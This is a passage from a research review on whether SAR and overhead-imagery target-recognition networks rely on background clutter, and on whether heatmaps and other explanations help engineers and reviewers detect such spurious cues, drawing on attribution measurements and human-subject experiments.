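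Each image, or chip, has one vehicle in the middle and grass around it. Radar engineers call the reflections from the grass "clutter". The collection covered three grasslands, but Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from a single location, so training and test chips tend to show very similar ground. Grass still varies from spot to spot, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that its height, density and water content all affect how it reflects radar. If one type of tank stood on the same damp grass in both the training and test images, a network could score well by recognising the grass.

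In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 chip and trained a modern network only on the remaining frame of ground, which was 16 pixels wide. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The collection details that might explain the link between ground and vehicle are not public.

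The 73.3 per cent measures the information in the frame, which a network trained on whole chips might ignore. To see what such a network uses, researchers have to train it normally and then alter the test images. Shaya reports that Belloni, Aouf and colleagues did this in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, and that accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent when they removed the clutter and to 27 per cent when they masked the vehicle. Some of the fall after removing the clutter may have come from the unfamiliar images, because the network had not been trained on chips with blanked-out ground.

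### Dividing the score between vehicle, shadow and ground

Li and colleagues set out to measure the reliance more exactly. They divided each MSTAR chip into the target, its radar shadow and the clutter, and calculated how much each region contributed to the network's score for the correct vehicle type. For this they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Let N be the set of regions and v(S) the score when only the regions in the set S are visible and noise covers the rest. The Shapley value of region i is

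φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of regions in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In practice this means uncovering the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the rise in the score when region i appears. Here is an invented example:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Clutter | 3 |
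| Shadow | 1 |
| Target and clutter | 9 |
| Target and shadow | 7 |
| Clutter and shadow | 4 |
| All three | 12 |

The three regions can be added in six orders. The clutter adds 3 to the score in the two orders where it comes first, 5 when it comes second, after the target, 3 when it comes second, after the shadow, and 5 in the two orders where it comes last, for an average of 4. The same calculation gives 6 for the target and 2 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full score of 12, so the clutter's share is a third.

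In the eight real networks that Li and colleagues tested, clutter contributed 27 to 50 per cent of the score, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle itself. The most accurate network, which got 98.2 per cent of the test chips right, also depended most on clutter, which supplied half of its score, while the target supplied only 27 per cent. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this. The exact shares depend on the noise used to replace hidden regions and on outlines that do not always fit the real image, but neither is likely to explain such a wide range.

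Two regions can also score more together than the sum of their separate scores. In the example, the target scores 4 alone and the clutter 3, but together they score 9. Li and colleagues also measured this surplus, and in seven of the eight networks it was largest for the target and clutter. An ordinary heatmap gives each place a separate value, so it cannot show that the ground mattered mainly because a vehicle was on it.

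Part of the explanation is brightness. The signal-to-clutter ratio compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

SCR = 20 log₁₀ (mean of target / mean of clutter)

A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a signal-to-clutter ratio of about 12 decibels. In MSTAR, this ratio differs between vehicle types but hardly changes from training to test images, so a network can use it to identify the vehicle type. Li and colleagues rescaled the ground in each chip so that the ratio varied at random within a narrow band. This reduced the ground's share of the influence on classification, but the larger networks still used the ground. They appear to have memorised its texture, which rescaling leaves intact.

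*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reached the opposite result, reporting that a network trained on MSTAR classified from the target alone. The evidence came from heatmap methods, including LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The finding may be right for that network, since networks vary a good deal in their reliance on clutter. But blanking out the ground tests that reliance more directly than looking at where a heatmap is red.

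### Keeping the ground out of the calculation

Designers have tried to stop networks from using the ground. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, built a network with an internal mask that separates vehicle features from clutter before classification. They also tried CBAM, a popular add-on that learns to weight some parts of an image more heavily than others, and found that it strengthened the clutter in some MSTAR images. Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, judged the same add-on more favourably because it moved the heatmaps towards the vehicle in the four images they showed. Both observations could be correct, because training for accuracy alone does not favour the vehicle over the ground when either predicts the label.

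The same problem occurs in photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduces synthetic pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, such as city streets and open country. Most standard remedies for misleading backgrounds failed almost completely on these pictures. The existing method that did well had access to the true outline of every vehicle, which a target-recognition system in the field would not have. The pictures are only loosely relevant to overhead imagery, but the results suggest that the problem is not limited to radar or to one old dataset.

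### Newer data and larger models

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, and they list the link between background and vehicle among MSTAR's faults. The new dataset has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, at four viewing angles, and the vehicles are no longer centred. Shaya repeated the blanking test on it. On the official random split, a network given only the background still identified the vehicle correctly 63.3 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. The position of the blanked square could also be a clue, but a network given only that position was right just 5.2 per cent of the time.

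A second official split puts different scenes into training and testing. The networks learn from vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then face factory yards, city streets and woodland:

| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |

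In a new scene, the network does better when the surroundings are cropped out. This is good evidence that the network trained on whole chips had learned to use the background, and that relying on it caused errors in the new scene. The gain of 8 points may understate the harm from the background, because the cropped square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box is only 45, so about two-thirds of the cropped picture is still ground. Most of the loss remains after the crop, so something besides the outer background also causes errors when the scene changes.

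Large pretrained models still rely on background cues. SARATR-X learned general radar features from about 180,000 images before it was trained to distinguish vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on the random split of ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 percentage points above the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. On whole chips, the two scored almost the same. Shaya suggests that the pretraining, which consists of filling in hidden parts of radar images, teaches a model a lot about terrain, but has not tested the idea. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) still lists separating target from clutter as a key challenge. These are all public research models, so their results are not direct evidence about a military system trained on secret data, but they are a good reason to ask its supplier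 for the same test.

### What heatmaps have revealed

Heatmaps also suggest that networks rely on the background. Shaya recounts that Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to an MSTAR network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Fein-Ashley and colleagues printed four examples from a plain network with 97 per cent accuracy, and in each the heatmap lay outside the vehicle or covered only parts of it.

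Bauer and colleagues at Sandia got more reassuring results with SAMPLE, a dataset of ten military vehicle types. Their networks, trained on simulated radar images, classified real ones with 87 to 94 per cent accuracy. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the vehicle, most clearly for VGG16, a large network. Those for the much smaller MnasNet separated vehicle from shadow less clearly. The training data may explain the difference from MSTAR. Simulated ground does not match real ground very well, so a network that relied on the ground would probably have done poorly on the real images.

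Bauer and colleagues also found that the methods disagree. They graded the maps from nine methods on six networks for faithfulness, stability and other properties. By their measure of faithfulness, Deconvolution looked sound on only two related networks, while a method that blanks out small patches looked sound on all six. Plain gradient maps were compact but had consistently low faithfulness. Bauer and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best for radar and that engineers should use several. Engineers have time to compare maps, but a reviewer with a queue of detections will probably see only the map the supplier chose.

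Ben Hassine's DLR project examined a detector trained on 748 large, ordinary aerial photographs with about 216,000 marked vehicles. Heatmaps showed that the detector relied mainly on roofs, shadows and the surroundings. In one case it missed a car, and the heatmap suggested that a building in front of the car had lowered the score. When Ben Hassine covered the building with black pixels, the detector found the car with a confidence of 0.51. Engineers can use heatmaps in this way to identify a possible cause of an error, then test it by altering the image.

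The false detections are more worrying for a reviewer, because roofs and shadows mattered in them as well as in the correct ones. One false detection rested on white surfaces and shadows that resembled those of a white truck, so the heatmap was red in the same places as it would be on a real truck. These are a few examples from a student project and don't show how often this happens. Bauer and colleagues cite a similar warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that the maps for correctly and wrongly classified images can look much alike.

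### A hot patch beside the vehicle

In a radar heatmap, a red area next to the vehicle may mark the vehicle's radar shadow, so it does not prove that the model used the wrong evidence. The shadow's outline depends on the vehicle's height and shape and is therefore evidence about the vehicle, unlike the texture of the nearby grass, which carries no information about what is parked on it. According to Shaya, Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0 per cent accuracy on MSTAR from shadows alone. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the shadow contributed between 20 and 33 per cent of the score.

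To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know where the shadow should fall. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length

h / tan(θ)

where θ is the angle at which the radar looks down. A vehicle 2 metres high has a shadow of about 7.5 metres at 15 degrees and only 2 metres at 45 degrees. A red patch 5 metres behind the vehicle could therefore mark the shadow in one image and bare ground in another. On a coarse heatmap, one blurred patch can cover both. Heatmaps computed from a black baseline may leave the shadow unmarked altogether.

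The shadow complicates the blanking tests too. If the pixels in ATRNet-STAR are about as large as its stated resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, Shaya's 80-pixel square extends only 5 or 6 metres from its centre. At low angles, a long shadow would extend beyond the square, so some of the "background" score might come from the vehicle's shadow. This contribution is probably small, because shadows would still be present in a new scene, yet the background-only score there fell to 6.9 per cent, close to what could be scored from the square's position alone.

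Some background cues are also invisible to people. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) deliberately tied one background pixel to a vehicle class in the training data, using a change that blends into the clutter. Another version altered the speckle, the grainy noise of radar images, across the whole background. If a model used such a cue, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would direct the reviewer to an area where they could see nothing unusual.

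### Insertion and deletion scores

The test that Ben Hassine used, which restores or blacks out pixels in order of importance, yields two numbers. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence, plotted against the share of pixels restored. The deletion score is the matching area for the share of pixels blacked out. A good map has high insertion and low deletion, and many studies combine the two:

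score = area under insertion curve − area under deletion curve

If the detector's confidence goes 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 as the software restores each quarter of the pixels, the insertion area is about 0.69. If confidence goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 during deletion, the deletion area is about 0.21, and the score is the difference, 0.48. In one of Ben Hassine's test images, a standard HiResCAM map had an insertion area of 0.33 and a deletion area of 0.50, for a score of −0.17. The pixels it ranked highest were therefore a poor guide to which pixels the detector relied on.

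A high score shows that the map found pixels that influence the model's confidence, but not that those pixels are proper evidence. If a model calls everything on a gravel track a launcher, a map with all its red on the gravel should score very well, because restoring the gravel brings the confidence back and blacking it out removes it. A map can also score well on a wrong detection, because the test measures the model's confidence in its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Bauer and colleagues object to grading a heatmap by how much of its red falls on the target, because a map with its red on the grass may accurately show what a bad model relies on.

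The test images are also a problem because half-blurred and half-blackened pictures are unlike anything in the training data. In radar images, a black patch resembles a shadow, and the model's confidence may drop because of this apparent new shadow. The tests involve no people, so the scores don't measure whether anyone would understand the heatmap.

### Planted reflections and degraded images

Researchers can run a stricter test when they know where the misleading evidence is. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) simulated an enemy who attaches small radar reflectors to a vehicle to change its label. Three reflectors cut the accuracy of one MSTAR classifier from 97.3 to 8.0 per cent. As a defence, the team used Bayesian networks, which hold a range of possible values for each internal weight instead of a single number. The software classifies the image many times,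 drawing different weights from these ranges, and raises an alarm if the answers disagree a lot. It then marks the pixels that most influenced the result.

With 50 of the image's 7,744 pixels marked, the maps covered between 54.9 and 90.7 per cent of the planted reflectors. They did best with a single reflector, covering 81 per cent or more, and worst with three, a stronger attack, covering 55 to 67 per cent. With ten pixels marked, they covered as little as 23.5 per cent.

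This is one of the more encouraging results for heatmaps, because the false evidence lay on the vehicle itself. But Ye and colleagues did not test whether people could use the maps, and they measured coverage only on images with planted reflectors. In service, most alarms might be false. At a setting that catches roughly 90 per cent of attacks, the alarm also goes off for about 20 per cent of clean images. If one image in a hundred carried reflectors, only about 4 per cent of alarms would be genuine, and in the rest the reviewer would be shown 50 marked pixels on an ordinary vehicle.

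Poor image quality can distort a heatmap even when no enemy has tampered with the image. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) blurred everyday photographs, shifted their colours and changed day into night. The heatmaps moved further from those for the clean versions as the images got worse. In a blurred picture of a man with a fish, the heatmap for the label "fish" marked the man. Retraining the network on blurred pictures improved its labels but did not repair the heatmaps, so a viewer could easily reject a correct label because its heatmap was wrong.

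Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to produce, from the blurred image, the map that an ordinary network gives for the sharp one. They call the result more faithful, meaning faithful to the original scene, and accept that the distorted map does represent what the network found important in the blurred image. Training the map to look right could therefore hide from someone checking a detection that the model was responding to the wrong thing in that image. They did not test haze in satellite images or speckle in radar images, though both degrade the picture and could plausibly distort the map in a similar way.

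### Similar images and missing vehicles

Researchers have tested similar-image displays much less in this way. Bauer and colleagues describe explanations that use training examples but apply only heatmaps. The reliance on grass probably affects similar-image displays too, because the nearest stored images can match a detection's background instead of its vehicle.

Another of Shaya's experiments bears on what happens when the store lacks the right picture. The network learned 30 of the 40 vehicle types at viewing angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten only at 15 degrees. When tested at 60 degrees, it recognised those ten types 9.0 per cent of the time and assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4 per cent, when no type had training images at 60 degrees. The network had apparently learned to classify anything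 seen from 60 degrees as one of the 30.

A display that draws its examples from the predicted class would then show the reviewer the wrong vehicle at a matching angle, which could look very persuasive. Shaya suggests a safeguard that needs no explanation method. The software has the angle of the new image and the angles in its library, so it can send the detection to an analyst whenever the gap between them is large for a plausible vehicle type. A similar-image display could also print the viewing angle under each picture.

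### From an engineer's test to a reviewer's decision

In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence company RTX argue that present methods of explaining target recognition fall short because they rank pixels, while an analyst reasons about engines, wings and tail fins. They trained a network to count aircraft engines in satellite images and applied Grad-CAM. Some of the heatmaps marked the engines, wings and tail, but others marked a single wing, or the edge of the image and hardly any of the aircraft.

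The network was also a stand-in for a sealed commercial model that an analyst might have to use. Its maps may not explain that model's answers, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Stramandinoli and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments with people can establish whether an explanation helps. Their complaint about pixels also still applies. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) finds that explanations for radar models often leave out the physics of radar reflection.

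Developers have begun to build such displays anyway. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, combine a detector for military objects in aerial images with SHAP heatmaps. To save time, the software draws a map only for high-priority classes such as tanks and artillery, for detections with middling confidence, or when the operator asks. With the example settings, a civilian lorry that the model labels "military truck" with a confidence of 0.91 would get no map unless the operator already had doubts. Al-Omari and colleagues say that their system helps the operator verify detections, but they compare it with two other detectors only on accuracy and speed.

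The tests on models are clearly worth running for developers. Blanking out vehicles and changing the scene can expose a model that has learned to rely on the ground instead of the vehicles. According to Shaya, these tests require two extra training runs per setting. Heatmaps can then help to find the cause. The developer can collect vehicles on other terrain, or refuse to field the model outside the terrain it was trained on.

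A reviewer has one image and one heatmap and cannot change the scene, so red on the grass, like red on the gravel track in the launcher example, is only a weak reason to reject a single detection. For it to count as a reason, the reviewer would have to notice the red, recognise that it marks grass and not shadow, and give it more weight than a confident label. None of the tests on models measures any of these steps. Even finding out whether people notice a spurious cue when a heatmap marks it requires an experiment with people.

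## Experiments in which people look for a flaw in the model

An engineer who takes over a finished model may not know what is wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays but responds to a hospital's tag that the engineer doesn't know about. They tested whether heatmaps, influential training images or concept scores would reveal such a flaw. A concept score measures how strongly a model's output depends on a feature that the user has named, such as "tag" or "floppy ears".

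People in these experiments judge a model rather than a single output, so the results apply most directly to whoever approves ATR software for use. The results still matter to a reviewer, because a cue that people miss after studying dozens of explanations is unlikely to stand out in one heatmap. The task suits heatmaps fairly well. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review, found benefits more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image.

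### Planting a cue

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set they altered the training images of one class, which for the hands was children who had not yet reached puberty. In one version they added a small tag reading "MGH" to every image in the class, in another they added a pattern of vertical stripes, and in a third they slightly blurred the background. A network trained on these images can recognise the class from the tag, stripes or blur alone.

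To check that a network really did so, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to some other class. They added the cue and counted how many images switched:

spurious score = P( f(x with cue) = j, given that x lacks the cue and f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the network's label for image x, and j is the class tied to the cue. If an engineer pastes a gravel track into 200 pictures of lorries and the network then labels 180 of them as launchers, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

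These cut-offs make the experiment clean but also easy. A radar network that gets a third of its score from the ground might fall between the cut-offs, and its flaw would probably be harder to see.

### What the heatmaps contained

Before involving any people, Adebayo and colleagues measured whether the heatmaps contained the necessary information. They compared maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

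- **Known cue.** The flawed network processes an image with the cue, and its map is compared with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue.** Both networks process an image without the cue. If their maps look alike, someone who has only such images gets no warning, so a high value is bad.
- **False alarm.** Both networks process an image with the cue. If their maps look alike, the sound network appears to have the flaw too, so a high value is again bad.

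The table gives the results for the hand X-rays with two heatmap methods. Plain gradients and integrated gradients came within 0.05 of SmoothGrad throughout.

| Comparison | Tag, SmoothGrad | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, SmoothGrad | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (high is good) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue (low is good) | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
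| False alarm (low is good) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

All the methods marked the tag fairly well, but none marked the blur. Even an engineer who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from these maps.

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values at each layer as it works back to the image. It marked the tag best, but its maps for the flawed and sound networks also looked the most alike. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this kind depend little on a network's upper layers. The method may therefore outline conspicuous objects whether or not the network uses them.

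The other methods had a milder form of the same problem. On the hand X-rays, SmoothGrad maps from a sound network scored 0.53 against the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.66 for the flawed network. On the dog photographs the figures were 0.73 and 0.76, so the maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network ignored it. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports tests with watermarks and image lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how useful it is to the task. Bright runway markings in a satellite picture might therefore turn red on a heatmap because they are conspicuous.

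Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a cue that nobody has suspected, but their result is less decisive than that. A similarity of 0.39 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. An engineer could use that difference only by comparing the maps with those of a sound network, and the measure does not show how much the maps of two sound networks would differ from each other. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure and argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues. Both papers measure the information in the explanations, which people may fail to use.

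### Two hundred people and a flawed dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group beforehand about possible spurious cues, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

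| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw only predictions were willing to recommend the flawed model, with or without the warning. People who saw heatmaps gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, and gave the sound model a 4. The heatmaps seem to have made them hesitate, but not enough to reject the flawed model. People who saw influential images gave every model a 3, so there is no sign that the images helped them tell a flawed model from a sound one.

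Only participants who were warned and given concept scores rejected the flawed model, which fits how the method works. To obtain a score for "tag", someone collects images with tags and trains a simple classifier to separate them from other images by the network's internal values. The score measures how the network's output responds when those values shift toward those of the tagged images. Someone who suspects the tag can therefore test for it directly, but someone who doesn't will see only scores for other features, which in the hand X-rays did not differ detectably between flawed and sound networks. The method also failed to detect the blur, even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it specifically.

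The ratings are an imperfect measure of whether people found the flaw. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) mentions that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of those who gave the flawed dog classifier a 3 or 4 may therefore have noticed the cue and not minded it. Differences of one point could also be due to chance. The warned group without explanations rated the flawed model higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance.

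### How influential images can give false confidence

Influential training images should help expose a planted tag, because when a model relies on the tag, the training images with the most influence on a tagged picture tend to be tagged as well. Adebayo and colleagues found that the share of tagged images did rise. But these images all came from one class, so the display also became more uniform. A common quality check counts how many of the top images belong to the true class of the picture under review, and the flawed networks did better on this check than the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn of "illusory confidence".

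If a model relies on gravel to detect launchers, a reviewer who doesn't suspect this would notice only that the five similar images show launchers, and would feel reassured. The reviewer also has to examine the right picture, because a launcher on tarmac might not bring up the gravel images.

Training images can reveal more than a heatmap when the cause of an error doesn't appear in the test picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a red patch in training pictures of sheep. The network then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not mark the patch because the test picture didn't contain one, but the most influential training images were sheep with the patch, and a heatmap drawn on those images marked it. This demonstration had no human participants. For overhead imagery, it suggests that training images could help explain why the software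 missed a launcher, which is a question more for engineers than for reviewers.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Heatmaps did much better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which reports three tests on a total of 1,150 people recruited online. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's labels, then guessed how it would label seven new ones. Some groups also saw heatmaps while studying, but not while guessing. Half of the network's labels were wrong, so a participant who named the animal in the photograph would score about 50 per cent.

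By the third round, people without heatmaps guessed correctly 62.9 per cent of the time, and those with Grad-CAM 84.1 per cent. People given SmoothGrad or a method that covers parts of the image scored about 78 per cent. Another group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas and did not depend on the network. They scored 61.4 per cent, so the gain came from the content of the heatmaps rather than from simply having a map to look at.

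The second test used leaves from two plant families that lay people struggle to tell apart. Heatmaps helped again, though less. In the third test, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no heatmap helped. Participants with Grad-CAM scored 54.1 per cent in the last round, compared with 58.8 per cent without it.

Colin and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity of the marked areas. If the heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears matters. Across the three tests, heatmaps were less useful the more alike the marked areas were. A viewer checking whether a model has mistaken a fuel tanker for a launcher faces much the same difficulty.

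They also found that deletion scores, which developers use to grade faithfulness, did not predict which methods would help people. Some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. A buyer of ATR software should therefore not take a good deletion score as evidence that analysts will learn anything from the maps.

### Where the heatmaps drew people's attention

In other experiments, heatmaps seem to have drawn people's attention to the object and away from everything else. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar training images: six in which the network had found the animal, three in which it had missed it and three in which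 it had reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples.

The heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1 to 60.7 per cent. Across all groups, though, participants did worse than chance on the network's mistakes, predicting 46.9 per cent of its false detections and 36.7 per cent of its misses. They expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. All participants had the similar images, so the experiment does not show what those contributed. Even with them, participants could not reliably predict the network's errors.

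Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With heatmaps, 83.9 per cent of these were things a heatmap can mark on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6 per cent without. People with heatmaps mentioned the background and colour less often. This could make it harder to discover that a network relies on the background, if its heatmaps mostly mark the object or are hard to read.

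In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave participants a different flaw to find. One network detected buses and trains, while the other had learned from mislabelled pictures and in effect detected cars, vans and lorries. The participants, who all had some experience of machine learning, studied 32 examples and then said which network was more likely to be right about new pictures.

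Without heatmaps, participants chose correctly 67.8 per cent of the time. This rose to 80.0 per cent with SmoothGrad on the examples only, but fell to 48.9 per cent with SmoothGrad on the test pictures as well. Neither difference from the result without heatmaps was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Im and colleagues also created ideal maps in which the difference between the two networks' highlighting always revealed the answer. The best result with these maps was 75.6 per cent, which was not a significant gain either. With only 42 people across seven groups, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement, so it is weak evidence that heatmaps do not help.

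The participants' comments are more informative. Of the 13 people who saw Grad-CAM maps, six wrote that the car detector relied on the background, the surroundings or the edges of the picture. The maps may well have marked those areas, since a car detector has no car to respond to in a picture of a train. But the labels were at fault, and an engineer who believed these comments would have looked for a background cue instead. In a second task, the participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change one network's answer. If the network had reported no bus or train, blurring never changed that. Of the people who saw no explanations, 83.3 per cent described this simple pattern, compared with only 12.5 per cent of those who saw real heatmaps.

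Sixt and colleagues compared explanations with simply looking at many pictures. They drew two kinds of imaginary animal that differ in the position of their legs, and trained a network on pictures in which colour and body shape also helped to tell the two kinds apart. They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192, who judged whether each of five features affected the network's predictions.

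One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's confidence in each label, and got 80.8 per cent of the answers right. A second group saw pictures altered to show what would have to change for the network to give a different label. They got 84.5 per cent right, which was not a significant improvement overall, but they were better than the first group at noticing that colour mattered (82.3 per cent against 59.2). A third group saw rows of example pictures with the relevant areas highlighted and got 32.2 per cent right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

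That third display resembles a combination of heatmaps and stored images, so such a combination might fail too. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, and people could not tell whether it referred to the colour, the shape or the legs. The display also caused false alarms. The network made almost no use of the background, but about four in five people who saw this display said that the background mattered, compared with about one in 25 of those who saw the plain grid. The display may have done so much worse than the concept scores in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues because it used features that software had found and nobody had named.

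### Visible, localised and suspected

A possible explanation for much of this is that a heatmap helps when the cue is visible, occupies its own area, and is one the viewer already suspects. Snow behind a wolf is easy to see and lies outside the animal. The blurred background was hard to see, and the colour of the imaginary animals occupied the same pixels as their shape.

The third condition is too strict. Nobody told the participants in the husky experiment about the snow, but half of the labels they saw were wrong. That gave them good reason to look for a strange rule, and they had 15 examples and repeated practice to help them find it. A reviewer who mostly sees correct detections has much less reason to be suspicious.

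The three conditions are not always enough, either. In the dog experiment, heatmap users who had been warned about possible cues still gave the flawed model a 3. One likely reason is that the heatmaps also marked the tag in networks without the flaw. To interpret red on a cue, the viewer needs to know how often it appears when the model is not relying on that cue.

A user who can change the scene is in a better position to find a flaw. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026), six people, most of them experienced in machine learning, walked around a room wearing a headset that projected an object detector's heatmap onto real objects. They tried to work out why the detector confused things, such as cans of beans and pet food, and could watch the heatmap change as they moved. One participant thought that a poster that set off the detector was a deliberate attack,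 then realised that the detector had just made a mistake.

In a second study, 13 of 16 people preferred the headset to heatmaps on flat pictures, although the headset took more effort to use. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two. Neither study scored whether people identified the flaws correctly. A drone operator could perhaps test a detection in this way by circling the vehicle, but an analyst with a single satellite picture could not.

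### Ground texture, runways and revetments

None of these experiments used overhead imagery, so the three conditions can only suggest where heatmaps might work. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training methods, divides cues into a coloured square in the corner, a background tied to the class, and a colour cast over the whole picture. In satellite images, a gravel track is most like the square. A colour cast might come from a satellite that supplied most of the launcher pictures, and no heatmap could locate it because it covers the whole image.

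Ground texture in radar images is a background cue that can be hard to notice, because a person may see nothing distinctive in the grass. Engineers still have good reason to suspect it, because vehicles and backgrounds are linked in MSTAR. Heatmaps have sometimes marked the ground, so this cue is less hidden than the blur was. However, a heatmap might also mark parts of the ground when the model is sound.

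Runways and revetments in optical images are more promising. A revetment is a wall of earth or concrete that shields a parked aircraft or vehicle from blast. It is easy to see, it occupies its own area of the image, and an experienced analyst would readily suspect a model of relying on it. The heatmap still has to be fine enough to separate the wall from what it shields, since one hot patch on a coarse grid could cover both.

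Analysts may also see nothing wrong with the model's use of a revetment, because they use such context themselves. A revetment is evidence that a military vehicle may be present, but it doesn't show that the object inside is a launcher rather than a lorry. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people who judged an AI system by its explanations seemed indifferent to overfitting (reliance on accidental details of the training pictures) and even rewarded reliance on shortcuts.

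Telling people to distrust anything outside the object would not solve this. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gave its participants roughly that rule. It explained the example of wolves and snow, then asked them to mark features that did not focus on the correct object. In radar images, people following the same rule would reject a vehicle's shadow, which is legitimate evidence of the vehicle's shape.

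Software can also search for cues that nobody has thought of. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, examine a trained network's mistakes and rank its internal features by how each would have to change to correct those mistakes. A feature may be a spurious cue if it would need to be stronger in missed objects and weaker in false detections. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) instead looks for features that a model relies on to recognize a class but that rarely appear with that class in ordinary pictures.

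Such a search could alert analysts to a possible flaw they would not otherwise suspect, for example by listing "earth wall" as a possible cue for "launcher". In the dog experiment, a warning and a heatmap together were not enough to make people reject the flawed model, which suggests following the search with a concept score for earth walls.

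## Experiments in which people accept or reject single classifications

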